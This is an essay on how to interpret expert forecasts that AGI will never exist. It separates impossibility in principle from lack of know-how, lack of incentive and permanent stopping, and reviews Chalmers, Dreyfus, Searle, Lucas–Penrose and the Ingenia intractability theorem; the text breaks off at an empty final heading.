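# "AGI is impossible" and "AGI will not be built": telling the two apart in expert forecasts

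## What "AGI will never exist" can mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds humans across nearly all cognitive work. Surveys regularly ask experts when they expect AGI, and some answer "never" or assign part of their probability to that answer. A person's never-probability is the probability they give to AGI never existing. People with quite different beliefs can give the same never-probability.

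Two respondents could both give a 10% chance that AGI will never exist, but for different reasons. The first sees a 10% chance that machines cannot think, whatever engineers do. The second expects engineers to learn how to build AGI, but gives a 10% chance to governments agreeing on a permanent ban. Their answers look the same in the survey's results, but they would react differently to news. If talks on a ban collapsed, the second would lower his estimate and the first would keep hers. If a machine began to pass every test that psychologists set for people, the second might keep his estimate, or raise it because alarming machines make bans more likely. The first respondent's reaction would depend on what she meant by thinking.

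### AGI by performance, by cost and by understanding

"AGI" has never had one fixed meaning. Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997 for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can be used in any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg independently coined the same term in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026).

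Most definitions since then are performance definitions, which specify what a system must be able to do without requiring it to understand or be conscious. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, make this their first principle and add a scale. Their "Competent AGI" does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and the highest level, superintelligence, outperforms everyone. But performance definitions set different standards. Morris and colleagues compare the machine with adults who already have the relevant skill. Burnell and colleagues would test it on ten mental faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, against a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes a well-educated adult as its standard. *Definitional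 alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that the general formula "matches or exceeds humans" specifies neither the tests nor the pass mark, so whoever claims to have built AGI chooses both.

A definition by cost requires the machine to do the work for less than a person would charge, or to earn money. OpenAI's charter leans this way with its "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Mustafa Suleyman's "Modern Turing Test" goes further, giving an AI $100,000 and several months to turn it into $1,000,000. Morris and colleagues see a difficulty with economic definitions because a system creates economic value only once somebody deploys it, and a firm might never deploy a capable system for legal, ethical or social reasons. They therefore count a system's potential, whether or not it is deployed. Whether "never" is true can depend on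 whether AGI is defined by feasibility (whether a machine could do the work) or adoption (whether people build and use it). If a permanent law prohibited replacing human workers, AGI defined by adoption would never arrive, even if a laboratory were already running a system that could do the work.

Defining AGI by understanding requires more of a machine than good performance. The philosopher John Searle used the name "strong AI" for the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands, a view he rejected. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) describes the debate over AGI as a conflict between definitions by process and definitions by performance. On the process side, Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) argue in *Process-Constituted Intelligence* that intelligence consists of attempting, failing and revising, so good outputs alone do not establish it. In *AI Must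 Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) acknowledge the view that a machine could pass every performance benchmark and still only simulate intelligence because it lacks subjective experience. They set this view aside because it gives engineers nothing to test.

One person can therefore say, without contradicting herself, that AGI by performance is coming soon, that AGI by cost will take longer, and that AGI by understanding will never come, because these are three different propositions. In September 2026, views on when AGI would arrive ranged from "never" to "now". When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people would later date the creation of AGI to about that time. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the organisers of ARC-AGI-3, a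 puzzle benchmark on which the model had scored 99.9% in its most favourable set-up, replied that saturating their puzzles does not prove AGI. Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI had arrived years before by some older definitions. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who holds that the first large language models already qualified, told him that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence, or when they are asking whether a machine has a soul or is conscious. When those people say AGI will never exist, they are not making a forecast about performance.

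A definition of AGI can also lead to "never" by requiring too much. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that no system with finite energy could do well at every computable task, because dividing its energy among infinitely many tasks leaves almost none for each. This is a fair objection to universal intelligence. They make the same objection to the definition by Morris and colleagues, but it is much less convincing there, because "most cognitive tasks" that people do is a finite set and human brains handle much of it using little energy.

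### Kinds of possibility

"Possible" needs to be defined as carefully as "AGI". A thing is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction, and physically possible if the laws of nature also permit it. It is within achievable resources if some civilisation could gather the matter, energy, data and time it needs. It is affordable if someone could pay for it and would think the result worth the money. Each condition is stricter than the one before. For example, a machine that holds a conversation by looking up a stored reply to everything anyone could say in an hour involves no contradiction and breaks no particular law of nature, but the observable universe has too few atoms to store the table of replies.

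In this terminology, AGI is impossible in principle if logic, mathematics, the laws of nature or the nature of mind rule it out, however much effort is spent. A proof that AGI needs more computation than the universe could supply would show this. If the requirement were enormous but achievable, AGI would still be possible in principle, even if it were never built. When *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) asked experts whether digital minds (computer systems capable of subjective experience) are "possible in principle", some pointed out that the phrase could mean either logical possibility or possibility under the actual laws of nature.

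Arguments against thinking machines often fail to separate these grades too. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, sort fourteen objections to conscious digital AI by their force. Some dispute only the theory that computation determines consciousness and leave open whether a digital system could be conscious. Others point to practical difficulties that make digital consciousness improbable, and a few claim that it is strictly impossible. The same sorting applies to AGI, where someone who reports a serious engineering obstacle may well be counted among those who think AGI is impossible.

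"No digital computer could do it" is also a narrower claim than "no machine of any kind could do it". Someone can hold that computation is what makes a mind and still deny that a digital computer could have one, if she thinks the computation has to be analog. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) uses this distinction against several well-known critics of AI. Roger Penrose, for example, holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures, but he allows that the brain is a mechanical system. Chalmers replies that people might then build an artificial system that exploits those processes, and that AI doesn't have to run on an ordinary computer.

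A critic who rules out AGI in every kind of machine has to account for the brain. If the brain is a physical machine, then at least one machine does human cognitive work. The critic must argue that the brain is more than a machine, or that no one could reproduce some part of how it works. Chalmers finds little evidence for the kind of dualism this needs, in which a nonphysical mind affects the brain in ways no one could emulate, though he does not consider the matter entirely settled. He also stipulates that a brain with implants counts as artificial, but a survey respondent who pictures a data centre may disagree.

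The claim that current methods will not produce AGI is weaker still. Campero and colleagues mention researchers, including Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun, who say that today's algorithms lack something essential. If one infers that every digital approach will share this flaw, the criticism becomes a practical objection to digital systems in general. If it instead points to a different approach that would work, it does not support the claim that AGI will never exist.

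### The chain that AGI has to complete

Four things have to hold for AGI to exist at some date. It is possible in principle. People can find out how to make it, given time and undisturbed work. Someone with the means has reason to pay for it. And nobody and nothing stops it for good. If all four hold, AGI exists sooner or later; if any one fails, it never does. A person's never-probability is therefore one minus the probability of the whole chain:

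P(never) = 1 − P(possible) × P(know-how | possible) × P(payer | possible, know-how) × P(unstopped | possible, know-how, payer)

The vertical bar means "given". Each probability after the first applies only to worlds where the earlier links have held. Someone estimating the chance of a permanent ban may think partly of worlds where AGI is a hopeless project that no government would bother to ban, but the formula requires the chance of a ban in worlds where companies know how to build AGI and have the money ready. In those worlds, both the pressure for a ban and the temptation to evade one are greater. Multiplying four estimates made without these conditions gives the right answer only if the links are independent.

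The same quantity is also a sum, with one part for each place where the chain could first break:

P(never) = P(impossible) + P(possible, no know-how) + P(possible, know-how, no payer) + P(possible, know-how, payer, stopped)

The parts do not overlap, so a person can divide her probability that AGI will never exist among them without counting anything twice. The woman who doubts that machines can think puts her 10% in P(impossible), and the man who expects a ban puts his in the last part. That part covers both restraint, meaning a deliberate decision by governments, companies or societies not to build AGI, and preemptive catastrophe, meaning a disaster that ends or cripples civilisation before AGI is built.

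Two conventions keep the parts separate. First, know-how means what people could discover if nothing interrupted them, so a nuclear war that ends research halfway counts as a catastrophe, not as proof that the problem was too hard. Second, a stop has to be permanent. A ban that lapses after eighty years delays AGI, perhaps beyond the end date of a survey, but doesn't add to the probability that AGI will never exist.

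The reasons experts give fit these links fairly well. Caviola and Saad also asked whether digital minds will ever be created. The considerations respondents gave against it were technical difficulty, lack of any incentive, a deliberate decision not to proceed, regulation, and a preemptive catastrophe. These concern conscious machines, where ethical reluctance probably matters more than it would with AGI, but the same links can fail in both cases.

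### Chalmers's defeaters

Chalmers made many of these distinctions in 2010, when he wrote about the "singularity", an explosion of intelligence in which machines design ever better machines. He calls a system "AI" if it is at least as intelligent as an average human. He argues in three steps, of which only the first concerns AGI: there will be AI before long, then AI more intelligent than any human, then AI far beyond that. By "before long" he means within centuries, and he qualifies each step with "absent defeaters".

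Chalmers supports this claim with an argument from emulation. He argues that the brain is a machine and that people will be able to emulate it, which means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour. If they do, there will be AI. Searle would object that such an emulation might lack a mind, but Chalmers avoids this objection by measuring intelligence wholly by behaviour, which amounts to adopting a performance definition. A second argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. A sceptic can answer that evolution needed enormous luck, or a history too complex to repeat.

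The emulation argument seems weakest in its claim that we will have the capacity to emulate a brain. Chalmers bases this claim on the thesis that physical processes can be simulated as closely as one likes, and on the general progress of science. The thesis establishes that emulation is physically possible, but not that anyone could scan a brain in enough detail or find the computing power. For those, the argument depends on continued scientific progress.

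He defines a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems from "manifesting their capacities to create intelligent systems". With motivational defeaters, people are disinclined to build AI or actively prevent it. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as disasters or a shortage of resources. A listener at one of his talks, writing for IEET, took the clause to mean "absent anything that may get in the way", which would make the argument almost a tautology. The paper's definition is narrower because it does not count a lack of capacity as a defeater, so the argument is wrong if people lack the capacity to build AI.

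His categories line up with the chain as follows.

| In Chalmers's terms | Where the chain breaks | Kind of "never" |
|---|---|---|
| The brain is no machine, or nothing artificial could reproduce its work | Possibility | Impossible in principle |
| People never gain the capacity to build AI | Know-how | Possible but too hard |
| Motivational defeater: disinclination | Payer, or a lasting stop | Does not pay, or restraint |
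| Motivational defeater: active prevention | A lasting stop | Restraint |
| Situational defeater: disaster | A lasting stop | Preemptive catastrophe |
| Situational defeater: lack of resources | Know-how or payer | Too hard or too costly |

The match is imprecise in two places. Disinclination covers both the case where people see no profit in AGI and the case where they see the profit but choose not to pursue it, and a forecaster would want to distinguish these. Resource limits are hard to classify because, as Chalmers notes in a footnote, one can say either that the shortage kept people from using a capacity they had or that they never had the capacity without the resources.

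He also discusses "structural" obstacles, such as diminishing returns when machines improve their successors, and "correlation" obstacles, where a self-improving ability does little to improve other abilities. These obstacles concern progress beyond human level, so they give no reason to think that AGI will never exist unless "AGI" means superintelligence. The same is true of *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2022), which later challenged the growth assumptions behind the intelligence explosion.

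Because of the clause about defeaters, a person can accept Chalmers's whole case for AI and still assign a high probability to AGI never being built. The argument supports the claims that AI is possible and that people can work out how to build it, but it does not cover how likely they are to stop. Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at over one half, and thought motivational defeaters were the most likely kind. But he doubted that active prevention could succeed indefinitely. When he raised the question with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government would not try to prevent AI, since a foreign power might then build it first.

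## Dreyfus, Searle and Penrose on whether machines can think

The best-known philosophical arguments against thinking machines concern whether AGI is possible in principle. Dreyfus starts from the way people cope with everyday situations, Searle from what it takes to understand a language, and Penrose from a theorem of mathematical logic. An expert convinced by one of these arguments may have a reason to say "never" about AGI, or only about one way of building it.

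### Dreyfus and programs that follow rules

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a digital computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new mathematical theorem. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) compared such predictions with the results. A chess program that Simon had helped to write had lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. Like chess, problem solving, machine translation and pattern recognition had shown quick early success and then little progress. Dreyfus asked whether these difficulties were temporary.

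Dreyfus thought that a digital computer can take in only separate, unambiguous items of information, which everyday life rarely supplies. Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, jockey and past results, but today's race may depend on its allergy to goldenrod or a quarrel between the jockey and the owner. A program that checked every fact that could matter would never finish, and one that left some out would sometimes miss the fact that decided the race. He thought people keep such possibilities at the edge of awareness and attend to them when they matter. He saw similar problems with goals and words. People often learn what they want only while solving a problem, so a programmer cannot always state the goal in advance. A word's meaning depends on its context, which consists largely of other words, so a program that has to settle the meanings of all the other words first can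 never settle any.

Dreyfus then sorted intelligent activities by how well computers could do them. Computers could handle rote association and simple formal tasks such as noughts and crosses, and could make a little progress on complex formal ones such as chess. He listed riddles, translation between natural languages and the recognition of distorted patterns as everyday, non-formal activities, and wrote "None" for the kind of program that could do them.

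Dreyfus argued that the kind of information involved set a boundary on what AI could do. His evidence that this boundary was near was weaker, because it came from the field's recent stagnation, which could end. He also admitted that nobody could say how closely clever programming might approximate human performance, and that anyone who demanded a proof of impossibility could always reply that researchers might at least approach the goal.

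Seven years later Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, traced the optimism of AI researchers to four assumptions. The biological assumption is that the brain processes information in discrete steps, using something like on/off switches, usually taken to be the neurons. He considered this a question for neuroscience and thought the evidence was going against it, since nerve cells seem to convey information partly by their rate of firing, which varies continuously. The psychological assumption is that the mind, whatever the brain does, works on bits of information by formal rules. He thought the support for this was circular. In his view, researchers saw promise in their programs' modest results because they already believed that minds work like programs, and they had little evidence for that belief except the programs.

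The epistemological assumption is weaker and so harder to refute. It is that rules can describe all orderly human behaviour, even if people don't follow them, and that a computer can use those rules to reproduce the behaviour. Dreyfus answered with the example of a cyclist. A rider who stays upright steers along a series of curves whose curvature is inversely proportional to the square of her speed. This rule describes what a successful rider achieves, but it doesn't explain how she does it, and Dreyfus denied that such a timeless rule could produce human behaviour from moment to moment. The ontological assumption is that the world consists of logically independent facts, so that a programmer can state everything relevant without referring to any situation.

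In Dreyfus's own account, intelligence depends heavily on the body. People's needs and skills organise what they perceive, so a person at work notices what bears on her task without first sorting through everything else. A programmer could not supply a list of these needs, because people discover many of them only when something satisfies them. In Dreyfus's example, a man who falls in love did not need that particular woman beforehand, but afterwards he does, and he sees himself as having lacked her all along. Dreyfus concluded that artificial intelligence "can never be completely realized", partly because a machine that exists only as a series of determinate states cannot simulate needs that are still indeterminate.

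Dreyfus also stated the best reply to this. The nervous system obeys the laws of physics and chemistry, so scientists could in principle write equations for what it does, and a digital computer with enough memory and time could solve them. The computer could then reproduce human behaviour even if no rule described that behaviour directly. Chalmers later used a similar argument from emulation. Dreyfus accepted that such a simulation is possible in principle, but objected that the computer would be processing information about chemicals, not the information that the brain processes. His objection doesn't matter under a performance definition, because an accurate simulation would give the same answers as the brain. His concession also weakens the point about determinate states. A weather model consists of definite numbers, yet it can represent a storm that has not taken shape, and a digital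 model of a brain could presumably represent a need that has not become definite.

Dreyfus's argument was narrower than the title of his book suggests. He criticised researchers who wanted to bypass the brain and the body with a heuristic program, one that applies explicit rules of thumb to explicit facts. He wrote that a computer could also simulate a large array of randomly connected neurons, but that the program for this would be "in no sense a heuristic program". He had no doubt that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like the human one, with sense organs and a body, would be intelligent, but he thought nobody could build one with the science of the day.

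Neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting the connections between simple units, became popular again in the 1980s. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart described them as a rival to symbolic AI, based on learning and statistics rather than problem solving and logic. They allowed that a network might behave intelligently without containing any theory of the world, which is roughly what Hubert had said about people. But they doubted that it would generalise as people do unless it shared much of the brain's structure and had human needs and a humanlike body.

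Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, put a similar question to researchers who had tried to build AI on the ideas of the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who had shaped much of Dreyfus's own account of skill. He thought they still had no good way for a machine to tell what had become relevant when its situation changed. He found a more promising model in the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's work on how brains learn what is significant. But he thought a successful program would also have to model a body very much like ours, with our needs, pleasures and pains. If he was right, this requirement would make AGI very hard to build, but not impossible in principle.

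The AI researcher Seymour Papert, in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), accused Dreyfus of treating his own failure to imagine an algorithm as a reason to think that none exists. Dreyfus's horse race example seems to support this criticism. He considered programs that examine each possible fact in turn and programs that exclude some facts beforehand, but a trained network does neither and can respond to an unusual detail that nobody listed for it.

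Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) later judged Dreyfus more kindly in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, which examined five famous cases. They counted any statement about future AI that could turn out false as a prediction, including claims of impossibility. They thought Dreyfus remarkably prescient for an outsider, because he foresaw that the optimism of 1965 would fade, and often for the right reasons, such as the trouble computers would have with ambiguity. His predictions were much better than those of the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth summer project, which gave AI its name, even though their credentials were much stronger.

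Armstrong and colleagues think Dreyfus went wrong by taking his conclusions too far. He wrote that researchers could for the present do nothing directly towards building intelligent machines, and that in the long run they should think of non-digital automata. By 2014 digital computers could beat everyone at chess, translate most passages intelligibly and win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Dreyfus later said that he had never called AI's achievements impossible. Armstrong and colleagues disregard this, reasonably enough, because the 1965 paper does say that a boundary exists.

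Progress since 2014 has weakened Dreyfus's claim about digital computers but supported his criticism of rules. Digital machines now do the kinds of task for which he had written "None", mostly using networks that learn from examples. Someone who accepts his arguments has good reason to say that explicit rules will never produce AGI, but much less reason to say so of neural networks, at least under a performance definition. The demand for a body may still matter for physical skills like cycling, but most performance definitions cover only cognitive work.

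### Searle's Chinese room

Dreyfus expected programs to fail at certain tasks, but Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagines one that succeeds. He pictures himself in a locked room, knowing no Chinese. People outside pass in pieces of Chinese writing, and he follows rules in English to choose which symbols to pass back, identifying them only by their shapes. His answers read like those of a native speaker, yet he understands none of them. He argues that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so running it does not make the computer understand Chinese either.

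The paper explores the consequences of two propositions about intentionality, the property by which mental states are about something, as a belief about rain is about rain. The first is that causal features of the brain produce intentionality in people and animals, which Searle takes to be an empirical fact. The second is that running a program is never enough by itself to produce intentionality. The Chinese room supports the second proposition. A program specifies what to do with symbols according to their form, and Searle sees nothing in this that could give them meaning. If both propositions are true, the brain does not produce intentionality simply by running a program, and creating it artificially would require duplicating the brain's causal powers.

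Searle's argument does not depend on the details of the program. He discussed 1970s software that answered questions about short stories, but said the same argument applied to any simulation of the mind on a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a digital computer. It therefore also applies to today's neural networks, which run on digital computers.

The systems reply is that the man in the room is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book and the stacks of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers by supposing that the man memorises the rules and symbols, does all the work in his head and leaves the room. The whole system is now inside him, and he still doesn't understand Chinese.

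This answer seems too quick, because the man's failure to understand Chinese does not entail that nothing in him understands it. A defender of the systems reply can say that by memorising the program he has acquired a second mind, which understands Chinese and knows no English. That sounds absurd, but so does the idea of memorising enough rules to hold a conversation, and our intuitions about such a feat may not be reliable. The philosopher Daniel Dennett made a similar complaint when he called the thought experiment an "intuition pump".

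According to the robot reply, the symbols lack meaning because nothing connects them to the world, so the computer should go inside a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle responds by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the legs, but he still understands nothing except the rules. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* recounts his further objection that the reply "tacitly concedes" that cognition takes more than manipulating symbols. The reply does concede this, but engineers can easily add a camera and motors to a computer. If causal connections with the world give symbols their meaning, then Searle's argument only works against programs that lack those connections.

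The brain-simulator reply is the hardest for Searle to answer. In it, the program simulates, neuron by neuron, the brain of a native Chinese speaker while she reads a story and answers questions about it. Searle replaces the computer with a man who opens and shuts valves in a system of water pipes, where each connection stands for a synapse in her brain. The right answers come out, but neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. Searle says the simulation copies the formal pattern of the firing neurons but leaves out whatever about real neurons produces understanding.

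In an extension of this reply, surgeons replace the speaker's neurons one at a time with chips that pass on the same signals. She goes on speaking Chinese and insisting that she understands it. If the chips only run programs, Searle has to say that her understanding disappears at some stage without any change in what she says or does.

Searle is right that a simulation need not have the properties of the thing it simulates. As he remarks, a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet. But some simulations do share those properties, as a simulated calculator does when it adds. The disagreement is about whether understanding is more like rain or addition. The Chinese room thought experiment can't settle it, because anyone who thinks understanding is like addition will not share Searle's intuition about the room.

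Searle wrote that machines can obviously think, because we are such machines. He held that an artificial machine could think too, if its nervous system were sufficiently like ours. He even accepted that a digital computer could think, if "digital computer" means anything that can be described as running a program, because brains can be described that way. But he denied that anything could think solely because it runs the right program.

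Searle's argument grants at the start that the man in the room gives perfect answers, so it doesn't support "never" if AGI is defined by performance. It doesn't support "never" under a definition by cost either, since a customer who needs a letter answered in Chinese will pay for a good answer whether or not anyone in the room understood it. The argument leads to "never" only if AGI is defined by understanding, and then only for machines that have nothing but the right program. A respondent who accepts Searle's view and still gives "never" a high probability must also believe that nobody will build a machine with the causal powers of a brain. Searle doesn't argue for that belief, and in the chain it belongs under know-how, a payer or a lasting stop, not under impossibility.

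Armstrong and colleagues agree that the thought experiment sets no limit on performance, and so they looked for predictions in the intuitions around it. They extracted three:

- Philosophical progress on how symbols get their meaning may help people design better AI.
- Symbolic AI will fail, because its designers credit simple programs with an understanding that the programs lack.
- Of two otherwise equal teams trying to pass the Turing test, the one that builds with brain-like components is more likely to succeed. (This assumes that a machine that understands finds it easier to act as if it understands.)

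They judged the first two correct, citing the field's move away from symbolic AI, and thought it too early to judge the third. The move fits the second prediction well but is poor evidence for the first, because engineers switched to systems that learn from data without settling where meaning comes from. The prediction about brain-like components now looks doubtful, since today's fluent conversational systems run on ordinary digital chips and nothing made of brain-like components has matched them. Artificial neural networks do resemble the brain in their formal structure, but Searle held that copying formal structure was not enough. He could accept all of this and still maintain that these systems converse without understanding.

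### Gödel's theorem, Lucas and Penrose

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system strong enough for simple arithmetic leaves some arithmetical truths unproved. A formal system consists of fixed starting formulas and fixed rules for deriving others, and it is consistent if it never proves both a formula and its negation. The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, thought that this theorem showed minds to be different from machines. His argument runs roughly as follows:

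1. Every machine is a concrete version of some formal system, F, so the machine can produce as true only what F can prove.
2. If F is consistent and includes simple arithmetic, a logician can construct a formula, G, that amounts to "this formula is unprovable in F".
3. Suppose F proved G. Then F could also prove that it had done so, which contradicts G, and F would be inconsistent. So a consistent F cannot prove G.
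4. But G states just that, so G is true, and we can see that it is true.
5. For any such machine, then, there is a truth that we can see and the machine cannot produce, so no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist, revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and gave it a more careful form in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). His later version uses computations that never stop, such as a search for an odd number that is the sum of two even ones. He numbers all the computations that act on a single whole number, so that C_q(n) is computation q acting on n. He then supposes that a procedure A contains every method mathematicians have for establishing that a computation never stops, and that A is sound, meaning that if A(q, n) stops, C_q(n) never stops.

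Consider A(n, n). It depends on only one number, so it must be somewhere in the list, say as computation k:

A(n, n) = C_k(n), and therefore A(k, k) = C_k(k)

If A(k, k) stopped, C_k(k) would run for ever. But A(k, k) and C_k(k) are the same computation, so it cannot stop. We have therefore established that C_k(k) never stops, but A cannot establish this, because it would have to stop to do so. So A does not contain all our methods. Penrose concluded that mathematicians do not find truths by following any algorithm that they could know to be sound.

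The logic is correct, and the dispute is about the word "know". Gödel's reasoning shows only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove this too. To outdo F, a mathematician has to know that F is consistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had objected to an earlier version of the argument in 1960 that she may be unable to find this out. If F described all her mathematical reasoning, it would be enormously complicated, and she would have to show that nothing in it ever leads to a contradiction. People make mathematical mistakes, and even Gottlob Frege, a founder of modern logic, built a system that turned out to be inconsistent. Gödel also proved that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. If the mathematician were such a system, she could trust her reasoning but not prove it consistent, which seems to be our own position.

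People, like machines, cannot consistently assert certain truths. In 1962, C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas cannot say so without contradicting himself, and nobody concludes from this that his mind is inferior to other people's.

Armstrong and colleagues find a different hidden assumption. Lucas compares people with an ideal formal agent that has already drawn every conclusion its rules allow. A program running on a real computer, like a person, draws only some of them. People can also still reason when they hold inconsistent beliefs, and some systems of logic also tolerate inconsistency.

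Penrose accepted that mathematicians make mistakes, but he answered that they can correct them, and that his argument concerned what they can in principle establish beyond doubt. He also argued that the builders of a mathematical robot know the rules by which they made and trained it, so they could in principle work out the formal system behind its firm conclusions and find a truth that system cannot prove. But knowing how a machine works does not show that its reasoning is sound. Engineers can read every number in a neural network they trained and still have no proof that it will never assert a false theorem.

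If Penrose's argument does work, it implies a gap in performance between computers and people, which Searle's does not. On Searle's view, a computer could simulate everything the brain does, and so behave just like a person, without understanding anything. Penrose holds that some of the brain's physical activity is beyond any computation, so a computer could not simulate it properly and the difference would sooner or later appear in what the machine did.

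It is less clear how large the gap would be. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, if Lucas is right, nobody can build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as humans, even in principle. Armstrong and colleagues write that his argument puts no limit on what machines can do, and draw from it only the weak prediction that self-reference will be a problem for advanced AI. Taken literally, the argument does set a limit, since the machine cannot prove its own Gödel formula, but the limit is tiny. A second machine that has this formula as an extra starting formula proves it at once, though it has a new formula that it cannot prove. Morris and colleagues measure their "Competent AGI" against the median skilled adult, who has probably never recognised the truth of a Gödel formula. A machine could lack that ability and still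 match such an adult on most cognitive tasks.

To predict a gap between people and computers that an employer would notice, Penrose must also claim that whatever lets mathematicians see the truth of G is at work in ordinary understanding. He believes this, and expects computers to fall short wherever a task really requires understanding. The theorem does not support this claim, and AI's recent progress in mathematics counts against it, though he could answer that AI has not yet been tested on a problem that needs real insight.

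Neither Lucas nor Penrose ruled out every artificial mind. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, Lucas (2003) looked back on his paper and explained that he had meant to show that minds are not Turing machines. In 1961 he had already allowed that people might one day make something out of silicon with a mind of its own. Penrose accepted that people might build an intelligent device if it used the same non-computable physics as the brain. No established theory contains such physics, but he expected to find it in a future account of how gravity makes quantum states collapse. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that neurons use it in microtubules, tiny tubes inside the cell. Few physicists or neuroscientists accept this, and Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that the quantum states would break down far too fast to affect thought. Today's quantum computers would not meet Penrose's requirement,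 because an ordinary computer can compute whatever they can, given enough time and memory.

| Argument | What it denies | What it leaves open | Definition under which it yields "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus's case against rules | Explicit rules applied to explicit facts can reproduce everyday intelligence | Neural networks, and an artificial nervous system with a body | Performance, but only for rule-following symbolic programs |
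| Searle's Chinese room | Running the right program is enough for understanding | Perfect behaviour by a program, and understanding in a machine with the brain's causal powers | Understanding, but only for machines that have nothing except the right program |
| The Gödel argument of Lucas and Penrose | A computer can establish every mathematical truth that people can | Most cognitive work, and devices that use non-computable physics | Performance, but only if AGI must match everything mathematicians could establish, and only for computers |

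## Recent arguments that AGI is impossible or out of computational reach

Penrose denied that any computation could match the human mind. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues accept that some program could match it, but claim to prove that nobody could find such a program through machine learning in a realistic amount of time. Machine learning, in which a program learns from data, is the approach behind most current AI. Other recent critics argue that nobody can model a mind mathematically, or that "AGI" is too poorly defined for anyone to say whether it is possible.

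### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who is trying under ideal conditions to find a program that behaves roughly as people do. Ingenia can sample what people do in different situations, with no errors or bias in the data, and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

To make this precise, they write each situation s and each behaviour b as a string of zeros and ones. The number n is the maximum length of a situation, so it measures how complex the situations are. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that a person might show in situation s. From the samples, Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

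Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that the program, given a random situation, does something a person might do. |B_s|/|B| is the probability of doing so by picking a behaviour at random, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program must exceed that probability. The margin can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than one over some fixed power of n. For example, it could be 1/n², which is one in a million when n is 1,000. Ingenia can also fail most of the time, as long as its probability of success meets the same condition.

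A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, the size of the input. Exponential time grows much faster. If a method takes 2^n steps and n is 100, a computer that does a billion billion steps a second would take about 40,000 years, and adding one to n doubles the time.

The proof borrows a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver gets random pairs (x, y), where y is 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true: either a short, fast program predicts y from x perfectly, or no short program does appreciably better than a coin toss. The solver has to find out which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this problem is intractable, and van Rooij and colleagues use his result as follows:

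1. Suppose that some method M solves Ingenia's problem tractably.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance and give its samples to M, with x as the situation and y as the behaviour.
3. Test the program that M produces on fresh samples. Do this many times and keep the best program.
4. If a perfect program exists, M will very probably have found one that beats a coin toss. If no short program beats a coin toss, M cannot have found one. The best program's score therefore reveals which case holds.
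5. M would then make Perfect-vs-Chance tractable, which contradicts Hirahara's result. So M does not exist.

Like most intractability results, this one assumes, roughly, that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. Mathematicians widely believe this but have not proved it.

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that because real engineers have worse data than Ingenia, their problem must be at least as hard as the one in the theorem. Anyone who calls AGI inevitable needs a procedure that will reach it in a realistic time, and they take the theorem to rule that out. They also reject building a mind one capacity at a time, because a tractable way to make and join the parts would be a tractable way to make the whole. In their view, any system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that seems human in casual tests but goes wrong in exponentially many situations.

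### Guerzhoy's reply

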